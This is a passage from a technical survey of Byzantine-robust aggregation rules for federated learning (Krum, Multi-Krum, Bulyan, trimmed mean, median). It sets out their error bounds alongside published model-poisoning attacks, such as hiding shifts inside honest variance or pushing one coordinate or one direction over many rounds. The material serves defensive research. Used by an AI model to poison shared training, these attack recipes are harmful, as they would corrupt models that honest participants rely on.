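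An operator who can run Krum's distance calculations has little reason to select only one update, and the worst-case error bounds that researchers proved for Multi-Krum in 2026 are never worse than Krum's. Multi-Krum is also easy to try in Flower, a software framework for federated learning. In its `flwr.serverapp.strategy.multikrum` module, the operator sets the number of updates to select, and a setting of 1 gives Krum.

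But the choice of m matters. With m = 6 in the original example, the server would have to include one copy of (10, −10), and the average would be (2.5, −0.83). One of the 2017 reviewers complained that setting m = n − f requires knowing how many participants are deviant. Krum's score already uses f, but a wrong guess does more harm in Multi-Krum because every selected update goes directly into the average.

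### Hiding a large change in one coordinate

Krum and Multi-Krum compare updates by the distance between whole vectors. The same distance can come from small differences in every coordinate or a large difference in one. El Mhamdi and colleagues built an attack that exploits this.

If a model has a million parameters and honest updates vary by about 0.01 in each, an honest update lies about 0.01 × √1,000,000 = 10 from the honest mean. Two honest updates lie about 14 apart, because both vary.

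A deviant sends the honest mean with 10 added to a single coordinate. This update's squared distance to an honest update is about 100 + 100 = 200, so its distance is about 14, roughly the same as between two honest updates. Yet the changed coordinate is off by 1,000 times the normal variation. The size of the change that can be hidden this way grows like √d, so larger models are more exposed.

In the attack, the deviants find the largest change that the server's rule will still accept, and all send the same vector with that change. Against Krum, sending identical vectors also helps because the distance between them is zero, which lowers their scores. The deviants don't need to see the honest updates, because they can compute an honest gradient estimate themselves and use it in place of the honest mean.

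The attack is consistent with Krum's proof, which guarantees convergence, but "convergence is not enough", as El Mhamdi and colleagues put it. A neural network's loss has many points where the gradient is zero, and some of them correspond to useless models. A large enough push to one parameter can move training into a region it would rarely reach on its own, where it may then converge to a useless model.

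The attack was tested against Brute, Krum and a rule called GeoMed. GeoMed picks the submitted update with the smallest total distance to the others. Despite its name, it isn't the geometric median, which doesn't have to be one of the submitted updates.

The MNIST network had about 80,000 parameters. For Krum and GeoMed, 27 of the 57 participants were deviant, the most Krum's condition allows. The deviants attacked only for the first 50 rounds, but under both rules the model was still useless 950 rounds later.

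On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the network had about a million parameters and 18 of the 39 participants attacked throughout. Krum's accuracy fell by 33%, and GeoMed didn't produce a useful model. Brute kept its accuracy on both datasets, but its test had only 11 participants because Brute can't handle many more.

These conditions are harsh because close to half of the participants are deviant. The step size also mattered, since the same false coordinate changes the model more when the step is larger.

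### Bulyan

The coordinate-wise median would have stopped this attack. Bulyan combines the two approaches. It selects whole updates by distance and then checks each coordinate. El Mhamdi and colleagues named it after Count Julian of Ceuta, a Byzantine general who betrayed the empire.

In Bulyan's selection step, the server runs a robust rule such as Krum on all the updates and moves the update it chooses to a separate set. It repeats this on the remaining updates until it has selected n − 2f.

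In the merging step, the server finds the median of the selected values in each coordinate. It then averages the n − 4f values closest to that median and discards the other 2f.

Bulyan requires n ≥ 4f + 3, so it tolerates deviants making up slightly less than a quarter of the participants, while Krum tolerates slightly less than half. Bulyan can handle one deviant with seven participants, but it would need 11 to handle the two in the running example.

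The larger number guarantees that selection leaves at least 2f + 3 updates, of which at most f are deviant. Honest updates are then a clear majority, so the median in each coordinate lies within the range of the honest values. Of the 2f values that the server discards, at least f are honest, and these are no closer to the median than any value it keeps. A deviant value can therefore enter the average only if it is about as close to the median as honest values are.

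In the example with a million parameters, this reduces the largest possible change in one coordinate from about 10 to about 0.01. If the noise is spread evenly over all coordinates, that is the normal variation of a single coordinate. El Mhamdi and colleagues describe this limit as being of order 1/√d because they express it relative to the scatter of the whole vector, which is 10 here.

The proof that Bulyan inherits Krum's (α, f)-resilience has a gap in the first stage. It relies on n ≥ 4f + 3 leaving at least 2f + 3 updates for every run of Krum. But when the server picks the last of its n − 2f updates, only 2f + 1 remain, too few for Krum's theorem, and colluders still in the pool can easily get one of their updates selected. The proof holds only if the server stops two updates earlier. The limit on each coordinate holds either way, because it needs only an honest majority in the selected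 set.

El Mhamdi and colleagues tested Bulyan with 30 honest participants and nine deviants, the most its condition allows. On MNIST with a large step size, Krum and GeoMed again produced ineffective models, even though less than a quarter of the participants were now deviant. With a step size one-fifth as large, both withstood the attack but learned more slowly than necessary. Bulyan matched the accuracy of averaging only the honest updates. On CIFAR-10, Bulyan was again the only one of the three rules that the attack didn't affect.

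Bulyan slowed training when there were no deviants and the mini-batches were very small. The slowdown was minor with 24 images per mini-batch on MNIST and 36 on CIFAR-10. Bulyan's computation time is of order n²d, the same as Krum's, because the server can reuse the pairwise distances each time it runs Krum.

Bulyan allows deviant participants to make a small change in every coordinate at once, and later attacks exploit this round after round. Its results against the one-coordinate attack show that it fixes the weakness it was built to fix, but do not show that it withstands every deviant participant.

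### Choosing layer by layer

Krum measures the distance between whole updates, so a neural network layer with far more parameters than the others can almost entirely determine which update Krum selects. *Improving (α,f)-Byzantine Resilience in Federated Learning via Layerwise aggregation and cosine distance* (García-Márquez, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one layer has 1.6 million parameters and another only about 600.

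To fix this, they run the rule separately for each layer and join the results, so different layers may come from different participants. They also replace the ordinary distance with cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two updates. Because cosine distance ignores length, the server first shortens any update longer than the median length.

They tested the changes with deviant participants that trained on random labels. In the CelebA test, the model had to recognise whether a celebrity was smiling, and each of 1,800 participants held pictures of one celebrity. In the CIFAR-10 test, the images were spread evenly over 200 participants. The table gives the average test accuracy over the last ten rounds under attack. The last column is for Multi-Krum with m = 5, which averages the five updates with the lowest Krum scores. García-Márquez and colleagues call this rule Bulyan,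 but it lacks Bulyan's coordinate-wise stage.

| Version | Krum, CelebA | Krum, CIFAR-10 | Multi-Krum, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.3% | 83.6% | 82.6% |
| Layer by layer | 84.1% | 86.0% | 82.7% |
| Cosine distance | 85.7% | 83.8% | 94.6% |
| Both | 88.7% | 84.6% | 94.3% |

The gains are uneven, though some are large. On CIFAR-10, choosing layer by layer did not improve Multi-Krum, while cosine distance with shortening added 12 points. Cosine distance made almost no difference for Krum on the same dataset.

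The case for the layer-wise version rests on its measured accuracy, because splitting the model can't improve the theoretical guarantee. García-Márquez and colleagues argue that it does, since Krum's angle α grows with √d and each layer has fewer parameters than the whole model. But α also depends on the noise relative to the gradient's length, and each layer has only part of the gradient. At least one layer must have a ratio of noise to gradient as high as that of the whole update, and the guarantee depends on the worst layer.

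That accuracy also has little to do with the attack. Without any deviants, the original Krum reached 72.4% on CelebA, almost the same as under attack, and the combined version reached 88.5%. The combined version mostly recovered accuracy that Krum had lost by relying on a single participant's update when each participant had pictures of a different person.

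## What a robust rule guarantees, and the limit no rule can beat

A rule with a breakdown point of about one half keeps its output finite as long as deviants are a minority, but a finite output can still be useless. For example, a server could compute the coordinate-wise median and then always add 1,000 to the first parameter. This rule is translation equivariant and has the same breakdown point as the median, but it would ruin the model.

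Rules that people use can also fail without breaking down. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, trained a classifier on the MNIST digits with 17 participants, four of them deviant, and gave the participants very different mixes of digits. Krum can withstand four deviants out of 17, so the deviants could not push its output arbitrarily far. But under two of the five attacks tested, its accuracy was only about 10%, no better than guessing among ten digits. Plain averaging without deviants reached 98%.

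### Error relative to the honest spread

Allouah and colleagues use a stricter measure, which compares a rule's error with the amount by which honest updates differ from each other. A rule F is (f, κ)-robust if, for any updates x₁, …, xₙ and every group S of n − f of them,

‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄‖² ≤ κ × Var(S).

Here x̄ is the average of the updates in S, and Var(S) is their variance, the average squared distance from x̄. If the updates in S are the honest ones, the squared distance from the rule's output to the honest average is at most κ times the honest variance. The condition must hold for every group S because the server does not know which group is honest.

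With κ = 1, the output can be as far from the honest average as a typical honest update is. With κ = 4, it can be twice as far, because the formula uses squared distances.

In the running example with seven updates, the honest variance is 0.04 and the coordinate-wise median has a squared error of 0.02, or 0.5 times the variance. In the harder case where both deviants send (1.3, 0.9), Krum has a squared error of 0.10, or 2.5 times the variance. The plain mean's squared error in the original example is more than 400 times the variance, and the deviants could raise it without limit by sending longer vectors, so no κ is large enough for the mean. No κ is large enough for the median with 1,000 added either, because the error stays at 1,000 even when the honest updates are almost identical.

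A rule that is (f, κ)-robust for one value of κ is also robust for every larger value, so the κ in a published proof may overstate the rule's error. Bareilles and colleagues therefore define the optimal coefficient κ* as the highest ratio of squared error to variance over all updates and all groups S. This is the smallest κ for which the rule is robust. The ratio from any single example gives a lower bound on κ*, but an upper bound requires a proof that covers every input.

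### The lower bound on κ

No rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f). Allouah and colleagues prove this with a one-parameter example in which f participants send 1 and the other n − f send 0. With n = 20 and f = 4, four participants send 1 and 16 send 0.

The 16 zeros may be the honest updates. Their variance is then zero, so the rule has to output exactly 0, however large κ is.

But the four ones may also be honest, along with 12 of the zeros, while the other four zeros come from deviants. The honest average is then 4/16 = 0.25, and the output of 0 has a squared error of 0.0625. The honest variance is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, so κ must be at least 0.0625 / 0.1875 = 1/3.

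For general n and f, the honest average in the second case is f/(n − f), and

- the squared error is f² / (n − f)²
- the variance is f(n − 2f) / (n − f)².

Dividing the first by the second gives κ ≥ f/(n − 2f).

The server receives the same 20 numbers in both cases, so a cleverer rule would not help. The vectors alone do not show whether the four ones come from attackers, from broken machines or from four hospitals with unusual patients. To tell an honest minority from a deviant one, the server needs other information, such as trusted data on which to test the updates.

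The bound rises steeply as the share of deviants approaches half. With 100 participants, it is 0.125 for 10 deviants, 0.5 for 25, 2 for 40 and 24.5 for 49. With 49 deviants, even the best possible rule can end up about five times as far from the honest average as a typical honest update is.

### How the rules compare

The table gives the known bounds on κ* for n = 20 and f = 4. In the formulas, c stands for (n − f)/(n − 2f), which is 1.33 here.

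| Rule | κ* is at least | κ* is at most | Formula for the upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any rule | 0.33 | – | – |
| Trimmed mean | 0.33 | 2.67 | 6c × f/(n − 2f) |
| Coordinate-wise median | 1.29 | 7.11 | 4c² |
| Geometric median | 1.29 | 7.11 | 4c² |
| Krum | 1.29 | 7.77 | (1 + √2)² × c |
| Multi-Krum, m = 16 | 1.33 | 4.43 | given below |

The upper bounds for the trimmed mean and the two medians come from Allouah and colleagues, and those for Krum and Multi-Krum from Bareilles and colleagues. The earlier bound for Krum was 6c, or 8.0, so the newer proof improves it only slightly. In both papers, Krum's score includes one more neighbour than in the original version, so the rule works whenever n > 2f.

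Bareilles and colleagues obtain Krum's lower bound from an example with 9 updates at 1 and 11 at 0, where Krum returns 0. If all nine ones and seven of the zeros are honest, the honest average is 9/16, and the squared error is 1.29 times the variance. The two medians also return 0, because more than half of the updates are 0, so the same lower bound applies to them.

The trimmed mean has a further advantage when deviants are rare. Suppose 50 honest participants send −1, 50 send +1, and a single deviant also sends +1. The honest average is 0 and the honest variance is 1. The median, the geometric median and Krum all return +1, because the deviant's value puts +1 in the majority. So κ* for these rules is at least 1 even though fewer than 1% of the participants are deviant. The trimmed mean drops one value from each end and returns 1/99, and its κ* is at most 0.06 in this setting.

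In general, the trimmed mean's κ* shrinks in proportion to f/n, as the lower bound does, as long as deviants are clearly fewer than half of the participants. This makes it order-optimal, meaning within a constant factor of the best possible value. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) still relies on this result.

The bounds for the median and the trimmed mean do not depend on the number of parameters. Squared errors and variances both add over the coordinates, so a κ that holds for each coordinate also holds for the whole vector. This is compatible with the finding that both rules get worse in high dimensions, because the total variance grows with the number of parameters. The trimmed mean can be order-optimal by this measure and still have a much larger error than iterative filtering when the variance is spread over many directions.

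A lower κ also doesn't guarantee better results against a particular attack. In the MNIST test with 17 participants, the lowest accuracy over five attacks was 58% for the geometric median, 27% for the trimmed mean, 19% for the coordinate-wise median and 10% for Krum. The trimmed mean has the lowest proven κ of the four, but the geometric median did far better. Allouah and colleagues suggest that average-case analysis might explain differences that their worst-case theory doesn't.

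### Why Multi-Krum is robust

The proof by Bareilles and colleagues starts from each update's score, which is its average squared distance to the n − f updates nearest to it, including itself. Let V be the variance of the honest updates.

1. There are n − f honest updates. An honest update's score is therefore at most its average squared distance to the honest updates, because the score uses the nearest n − f.
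2. Averaged over all honest updates, that distance is 2V. Multi-Krum selects the m lowest scores, with m no larger than n − f, so the selected updates have an average score of at most 2V, even if some of them are deviant.
3. The n − f updates nearest to any given update include at least n − 2f honest ones. A selected update with a low score must therefore be close to many honest updates, and so to their average.

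Together, these steps give the upper bound (1 + √2)² × c for every m, including Krum's m = 1. A second bound uses the fact that at most f of the m selected updates are deviant, so they make up a smaller share of the average when m is larger:

κ* ≤ c × (√((n − 2f)/m) + √(2f/m) + f/m)².

With n = 20 and f = 4, the second bound is lower than the first for m ≥ 10, and it falls to 4.43 at m = 16.

The lower bound for m = n − f comes from another example. Four participants send −1, 12 send 0 and four send a number just below +1. Multi-Krum selects the 12 zeros and the four positive values, which are slightly closer to the rest than the values at −1, and returns about 0.25. If the positive values are the deviant ones, the rule has discarded four honest values and included four deviant ones. The honest average is −0.25, so the error is about 0.5, twice the error in the earlier example with four ones,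 and κ* is at least four times the bound that applies to every rule.

Multi-Krum has a better guarantee than Krum. With 100 participants, ten deviants and m = 90, the upper bound on κ* is 2.6 for Multi-Krum and 6.6 for Krum. These results do not prove that Multi-Krum's κ* is lower, because the ranges between the two rules' lower and upper bounds overlap for every n and f. With n = 20 and f = 4, Multi-Krum's lower bound is slightly above Krum's.

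Bareilles and colleagues describe their result as the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust, but *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) had already proved a related property for a slightly modified version. That property bounds the error by a multiple of the largest distance between any two honest updates. The square of that distance can be up to 2(n − f) times the variance, so the 2022 result also implies a finite κ, though possibly one much larger than theirs.

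### From one merge to a whole training run

The coefficient κ describes a single merge. To draw conclusions about training, Allouah and colleagues also assume that the variance of the honest participants' gradients is at most G², with the same constant G² for every w. Each gradient is computed over all of a participant's data, so the variance comes from differences between datasets, not from mini-batch noise.

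Let ℓ(w) be the average loss of the honest participants, ℓ* its lowest possible value, w₀ the starting parameters and L a limit on how fast the gradients change as w moves. In each step, honest participants send their gradients at the shared model, the server merges all the gradients it receives into a vector R, and the new parameters are w − R/L. After T steps, the server keeps the model ŵ at which R was shortest. If the rule is (f, κ)-robust, then

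‖∇ℓ(ŵ)‖² ≤ 4κG² + 4L(ℓ(w₀) − ℓ*)/T.

The second term vanishes as the number of steps grows. The first remains however long training runs.

A short calculation shows where such a bound comes from. For a loss of this kind, each step satisfies

ℓ(w − R/L) ≤ ℓ(w) − (‖∇ℓ(w)‖² − ‖R − ∇ℓ(w)‖²) / 2L.

The term ‖R − ∇ℓ(w)‖² is the squared error of the merge, which is at most κG². Each step therefore lowers the loss as long as the squared gradient is larger than κG². Since the loss cannot fall below ℓ*, the gradient can't stay above that level forever. Adding up all T steps shows that the squared gradient is, on average over the run, at most

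κG² + 2L(ℓ(w₀) − ℓ*)/T.

*Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) proves this version, which has no factor of 4 before κG². This version bounds the gradient on average over all the steps, while the earlier theorem bounds it at one model that the server can identify.

If all honest participants have the same data, G² is zero, and any rule with a finite κ lets training reach a point where the gradient is zero. Mini-batches add noise to the updates, which Allouah and colleagues reduce by having participants send a running average of their gradients, called momentum. The remaining error is then at most 36κG² on average, plus terms that vanish as training continues.

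### Why some error always remains

No learning algorithm can remove the remaining error completely. *Fixing by Mixing* gives a lower bound of order (f/n)G² on the squared gradient that holds for every such algorithm. The argument resembles the one with zeros and ones, but here the deviants follow the training procedure on made-up data, so they do nothing visibly wrong.

Suppose n − f participants have the loss ½w², which is minimized at w = 0, and the other f have the loss ½(w − a)², which is minimized at w = a. The server can't determine whether the f deviant participants are the second group or f members of the first.

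- If the second group is deviant, the honest gradient is w.
- If f members of the first group are deviant, the honest gradient is w − af/(n − f).

Whatever w the algorithm chooses, at least one of these gradients is no shorter than half the difference between them, or af/(2(n − f)). The variance of the honest gradients in the second case is a²f(n − 2f)/(n − f)² at every w. If a is chosen so that this equals G², the squared gradient in the worse case is at least

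¼ × f/(n − 2f) × G².

For the trimmed mean, the upper and lower bounds match up to a constant factor, but that factor is large. With n = 20 and f = 4, the lower bound is 0.083G², while the trimmed mean's proven κ gives an upper bound of 2.67G² on the average over a long run, 32 times as much. A rule with κ = f/(n − 2f) would reduce the factor to four, but *Robust Distributed Learning* reports that no such rule was known in 2023.

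### When G² does not exist

The assumption of a fixed G² fails for some simple problems. In one example from *Robust Distributed Learning*, two honest participants fit a line with a single parameter w. One has the loss ½w², and the other's data make its loss constant. Their gradients are w and 0, so the variance is w²/4, which exceeds any fixed G² when w is far enough from zero.

The paper therefore lets the variance grow with the gradient of the average loss:

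variance at w ≤ G² + B²‖∇ℓ(w)‖².

This weaker assumption lowers the share of deviants that any algorithm can withstand. Instead of one half, the limit becomes

f/n < 1/(2 + B²).

Deviants must make up less than a third of the participants when B² = 1, and less than a quarter when B² = 2. For a rule with coefficient κ, the proof also requires κB² < 1, and the remaining error rises from κG² to κG²/(1 − κB²).

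To test whether real training can fail when fewer than half the participants are deviant, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues trained a logistic regression model on MNIST with ten honest participants, each holding images of only one digit. They added between one and nine deviants, which sent reversed gradients. The server used the trimmed mean, Krum, the coordinate-wise median or the geometric median, each after a step that mixed nearby updates. All four failed once more than a quarter of the participants were deviant.

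That would fit B² = 2, but G and B could only be estimated roughly for this task. The experiment therefore gives stronger support to the claim that the limit can lie well below one half than to the exact value the formula gives. In a separate test on least-squares regression, where the constants could be computed, the measured error followed the shape of the theoretical curve. When more than a quarter of participants were deviant, however, the theoretical bound on the error was larger than the loss at the start of training, so it guaranteed nothing useful.

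### What the convergence theorem covers

The theorem guarantees that the honest participants' average loss has a small gradient at the final model, so no small change to the parameters would lower that loss quickly. A small gradient also implies that the loss is close to its minimum when the loss is bowl-shaped, but not when the model is a neural network.

The guarantee concerns an average over participants and their training examples, so a model can satisfy it and still work badly for one hospital whose patients differ from those at other hospitals.

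The theorem also doesn't restrict what the model does on any particular input. A deviant that makes the model misread one rare kind of road sign may barely change the average loss. If the honest data contain no such signs, the honest loss and its gradient may not change at all. Even a perfect value of κ wouldn't rule this out, because κ measures the distance between vectors, not how a change in the parameters affects the model's behaviour.

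### Setting f too low or too high

An operator has to choose f, the number of deviant participants the rule is set to withstand, before knowing b, the actual number. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, analyse what happens when f and b differ.

If f is set too low, the guarantee can disappear. Chen, Zhang and Huang prove that when a trimmed mean trims too little, training can diverge from any starting point and with any constant step size. The median and the geometric median avoid this risk because they don't require a value for f.

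If f is too high, the rule still works but is less accurate. The example with f ones and n − f zeros shows why. A rule set to withstand f deviants has to output 0, since it must allow for all the ones being deviant. If only b participants are deviant and all the ones are honest, the honest average is f/(n − b). Dividing the squared error by the honest variance gives

κ ≥ f / (n − b − f).

With 20 participants and four deviants, the bound is 0.33 for f = 4 and 1.29 for f = 9. Even with no deviants (b = 0), it is f/(n − f), which is above zero whenever f is. Yang, Shi and Li (2025) had already studied this case in *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning* and found that the worst-case error grows with the number of deviants a rule can tolerate.

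Chen, Zhang and Huang also show that a version of Krum with a mixing step comes within a factor of 84 of the bound for any b up to f. The factor is so large that the result mainly shows how the error scales. For n = 20 and f = b = 4, this guarantee allows a κ of 28, compared with 2.67 for the trimmed mean.

Their experiment gives a better idea of how much accuracy is lost in practice. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 16 participants, who each took many local steps per round, and combined the updates with the trimmed mean. In some runs no participants were deviant, and in others four were deviant and sent random noise. The table shows test accuracy when the participants' mixes of image classes were very different and when they were similar.

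| f | No deviants, different data | No deviants, similar data | Four deviants, different data | Four deviants, similar data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6% | 80.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 51.9% | 78.3% | 11.5% | 25.7% |
| 4 | 48.5% | 77.9% | 54.6% | 75.8% |
| 5 | 47.3% | 77.7% | 49.8% | 75.8% |
| 7 | 43.4% | 77.9% | 43.7% | 74.0% |

With four deviants and similar data, setting f one too low lowered accuracy by 50 percentage points, while setting it one too high barely lowered it. An operator in that position should choose a high f. The choice is harder when participants' data differ, because a high f can also lower accuracy substantially. Setting f to seven when there were no deviants lowered it by 22 points, because the trimmed mean discarded 14 of the 16 honest values in every coordinate.

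With different data and f = 4, accuracy was higher with four deviants than with none, the opposite of what the worst-case formula would suggest. This is probably because the deviants' noise was so extreme that it made up four of the eight values the rule trims in each coordinate, so the server discarded only four honest values instead of eight. The rule would trim deviants less reliably if they stayed within the honest range, and choosing the right f would then protect the model less well than it did here.

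## Small deviations that add up over many rounds

In Chen, Zhang and Huang's test, the deviants sent noise so extreme that the trimmed mean easily discarded it. Colluders who know how honest updates vary can send errors that are harder to filter out. Honest participants compute gradients from small random batches of data, so their gradients differ even when all their data come from one source. A deviant can therefore send a vector that is wrong in every coordinate but looks no more unusual than an honest one.

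### Hiding inside honest variation

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) studies this kind of attack. The colluders estimate the mean and standard deviation of the honest values for each parameter, and all of them send the mean plus a fixed number of standard deviations. They can estimate these well without seeing the honest updates because their own data come from the same source as the honest participants' data.

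How far the deviants can shift their value depends on how many honest participants report a more extreme one. Suppose 24 of 50 participants are deviant. If at least two honest participants report a more extreme value than the deviants, those two and the 24 deviants form a majority of 26, and the median lands on the deviants' value. Baruch and colleagues therefore look for the value that two participants in 50, or 4%, should exceed. In a normal distribution, this is 1.75 standard deviations above the mean.

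The calculation allows slightly too large a deviation, because only 26 of the 50 participants are honest, and 4% of 26 is about one. Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantines can also Learn from History*, count only the honest participants in the same formula, which gives about 1.43.

Deviants gain little against the median by sending modest values rather than enormous ones. If they sent enormous values, the median would be the average of the two highest honest values, which for 26 draws from a normal distribution is again about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. Krum, however, would reject enormous vectors but can easily select modest ones. A vector one standard deviation from the honest mean in every coordinate is about as far from an honest update as two honest updates are from each other. As in the one-coordinate attack, sending identical copies lowers the deviants'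 Krum scores further.

None of this contradicts the guarantees. If the server's output is off by one standard deviation in every coordinate, its squared error equals the honest variance. That ratio of 1 is below the proven upper bounds on κ for 20% deviants, which range from 2.67 to 7.77.

According to the paper's abstract, corrupting 20% of the participants is enough to "degrade a CIFAR10 model's accuracy by 50%". The evidence is a test with 51 participants in which about a fifth shifted every parameter by one standard deviation. The model reached 59.6% accuracy without an attack, so the reported drops of up to 66% must be relative to that figure, not percentage points. The last column below is calculated on that basis.

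| Rule | Relative drop | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 28% | 43% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | 33% |
| Bulyan | 52% | 29% |
| Krum | 66% | 20% |

The headline claim is therefore accurate for Bulyan and an understatement for Krum. The version of the trimmed mean used inside Bulyan, which averages the values closest to the median, lost slightly less than half its accuracy. The paper's table of accuracies at different shifts comes from a separate test, in which every participant shifted its parameters and the server took a plain mean. In that test, a shift of one standard deviation reduced accuracy to 20.9%. Krum's accuracy fell to almost exactly that level with only a fifth of the participants deviant, as one would expect if Krum chose a deviant's vector in nearly every round.

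The plain mean did best because it diluted the shift. If a fifth of the participants shift their updates by one standard deviation, the mean moves by only 0.2 standard deviations. Bulyan's selection stage concentrates the shift instead. With 51 participants, 12 of them deviant, it keeps 27 updates, and if these include all 12 deviant ones, the deviant share rises from 24% to 44%.

The test also used a shift of one standard deviation, although the formula above gives only about half that for ten deviants among 51 participants. The attack was therefore less finely tuned than the 24-of-50 example suggests, but it still did a lot of damage.

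### Close to the honest mean and pointing the wrong way

A step reduces the loss only if it points less than 90 degrees away from the direction of steepest descent. *Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) points out that bounding the distance between the aggregator's output and the true gradient doesn't ensure this. An output near a long gradient must point roughly the same way, but if the gradient is shorter than the permitted error, the output can point in the opposite direction.

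In an example with one parameter, three honest participants send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.1, and two deviants send −4 and −2. The median is −0.1, only 0.2 from the honest mean, but it has the wrong sign, so the server moves the parameter in the wrong direction. The squared error is 1.5 times the honest variance. With two deviants among five participants, no rule can have a κ below 2, so even the best possible rule could not guarantee a squared error below twice the honest variance, which is more than the median's error here.

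Xie and colleagues prove that deviants can turn the median against the true gradient, on average, when they are one short of a majority and every coordinate of the gradient is smaller than

σ / √(n − f − 1),

where σ is the smallest standard deviation of any coordinate among the honest gradients. With 25 participants and 12 deviants, the threshold is about 0.29σ. Training eventually reaches this condition, because gradients shrink near a minimum.

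Deviants can exploit a similar weakness in Krum by sending a short vector pointing backwards, instead of the values far out on the wrong side that defeat the median. The short vector is close to the honest updates because both are close to zero at that stage. Krum's convergence theorem doesn't rule this out, since the theorem applies only when the gradient is long compared with the noise.

In experiments on CIFAR-10, 25 participants first trained normally. Then either 12 of them attacked the median or 11 attacked Krum. Both rules failed. Training with the median stopped making progress even when the deviants sent only zeros.

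These results help explain why both rules did so well in their first tests. The flipped labels in Yin and colleagues' test probably produced wrong values on both sides of the honest ones, and such errors largely cancel in a median. Blanchard and colleagues had already tested Krum against a reversed gradient, but they made it very long, and Krum easily excludes long vectors.

Almost half of the participants in these experiments were deviants, so the results are weak evidence of what a small minority can do. Training also meets the gradient condition near a minimum, so the condition alone implies that the model stops improving, not that it collapses. With small batches, however, noise can exceed the gradient in many coordinates long before the model performs well.

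### Attacks built for one rule

An attacker who knows the server's aggregation rule can choose its vectors to exploit that rule. Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019) did this for Krum, the trimmed mean and the median in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*. In each round, their attack tries to move the shared model as far as possible against the direction it would otherwise have taken.

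Such an attack can succeed against the trimmed mean even when the server discards every deviant value. Suppose 20 of 100 participants are deviant, all of them report values above the honest range, and the server trims 20 values from each end. This removes all the deviant values and the 20 lowest honest ones. The server then averages the top 60 of the 80 honest values. If the honest values follow a normal distribution, the result is about 0.42 standard deviations too high. Under the same assumptions, the median is about 0.32 standard deviations too high.

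Fang and colleagues tested the attacks with 100 participants, 20 of them deviant. The data differed moderately between participants. The table gives the percentage of test images that neural networks misclassified. CH-MNIST contains images of tissue from patients with colorectal cancer. With "partial knowledge", the attacker sees only the data and models of the participants it controls.

| Dataset and rule | No attack | Flipped labels | Partial knowledge | Full knowledge |
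|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Krum | 11 | 10 | 75 | 77 |
| MNIST, trimmed mean | 6 | 7 | 14 | 23 |
| MNIST, median | 6 | 16 | 28 | 32 |
| Fashion-MNIST, Krum | 16 | 16 | 90 | 91 |
| Fashion-MNIST, trimmed mean | 10 | 12 | 26 | 28 |
| Fashion-MNIST, median | 9 | 12 | 21 | 29 |
| CH-MNIST, Krum | 29 | 43 | 73 | 81 |
| CH-MNIST, trimmed mean | 17 | 37 | 69 | 69 |
| CH-MNIST, median | 17 | 17 | 57 | 63 |

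Krum did worst throughout, and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in ten classes, it was no better than guessing. Neither the median nor the trimmed mean was consistently better than the other.

Keeping honest updates secret gives only weak protection. In most rows, full knowledge of those updates helped the deviants little. To attack the trimmed mean, they mainly need to know whether each parameter is about to rise or fall. On MNIST, partial knowledge was enough to guess this correctly for 76% of the parameters.

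The error rates are consistent with Yin and colleagues' theorems, whose guarantees hold only up to an unknown constant. Fang and colleagues note that such a guarantee can hold for a model that is useless in practice.

### Small shifts matter if they line up

Random errors partly cancel over many rounds. If each of 10,000 rounds adds an independent random error of size 1, the total is typically about 100, the square root of 10,000. A bias of 0.1 that always points the same way adds up to 1,000 over the same rounds.

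Özfatura and colleagues tested whether this explains the damage in Baruch's attack. They ran the attack against the trimmed mean on CIFAR-10, then repeated it with the sign of the shift reversed every other round. Each shift was as large as before, but training converged normally. In the original attack, the shifts in consecutive rounds had a cosine similarity of 0.94, where 1 means exactly the same direction. The attackers did not have to arrange this alignment, because the shifts are proportional to the spread of the honest updates, which changes slowly during training.

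Fang's attack, by contrast, partly undoes itself, because the deviants sometimes reverse the direction in which they push a parameter. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2024) reports how often this happened when the attack was run against the trimmed mean on MNIST. In most of the first 1,000 rounds, the deviants reversed direction on about 10% of the parameters per round, and the model had a high error rate. Later they reversed direction on more than 40% per round, and the model recovered.

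In one attack, the deviant participants keep pushing the model in a single random direction chosen at the start. They see only the shared model, and don't know the server's aggregation rule or anything about the honest participants' data. With 240 deviant and 1,200 honest participants, the attack raised the error rate by 16 to 91 percentage points across five datasets and nine aggregation rules, including the median, the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum. In 29 of the 45 combinations, the model ended up close to random guessing or worse. A rule that limits the damage in each round can apparently still let enough build up over many rounds to ruin the model.

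### What a rule without memory cannot do

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021) prove in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* that this weakness affects every rule that ignores who sent what in earlier rounds. These rules include the median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median, Krum and Bulyan. They would give the same result if the server shuffled the participants' names before each round.

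The theorem uses three quantities:

- δ is the fraction of participants that are deviant.
- σ² limits the noise in honest gradients. It is the largest average squared distance between an honest participant's mini-batch gradient and the true gradient, over all coordinates together.
- μ is the minimum curvature of a bowl-shaped loss.

For any such method, there is a training problem on which the final loss stays above its minimum by an amount of order δσ²/μ, however many rounds the server runs. All honest participants draw their data from the same source, so differences between them do not cause the error.

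A simple calculation gives the form of the expression. Suppose the deviants add a constant bias b to the gradient. With the loss ½μx², training stops where the true gradient μx cancels the bias, at a distance b/μ from the minimum. The loss there is b²/(2μ). Deviants can hide a bias with b² of about δσ² in the noise, which gives a loss of δσ²/μ up to a constant. The loss is larger when μ is smaller because the true gradient grows more slowly with distance, so training stops farther from the minimum.

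The proof describes two situations that such a server can't tell apart. In an example with 1,000 participants, up to 120 are deviant, μ = 1 and σ = 1.

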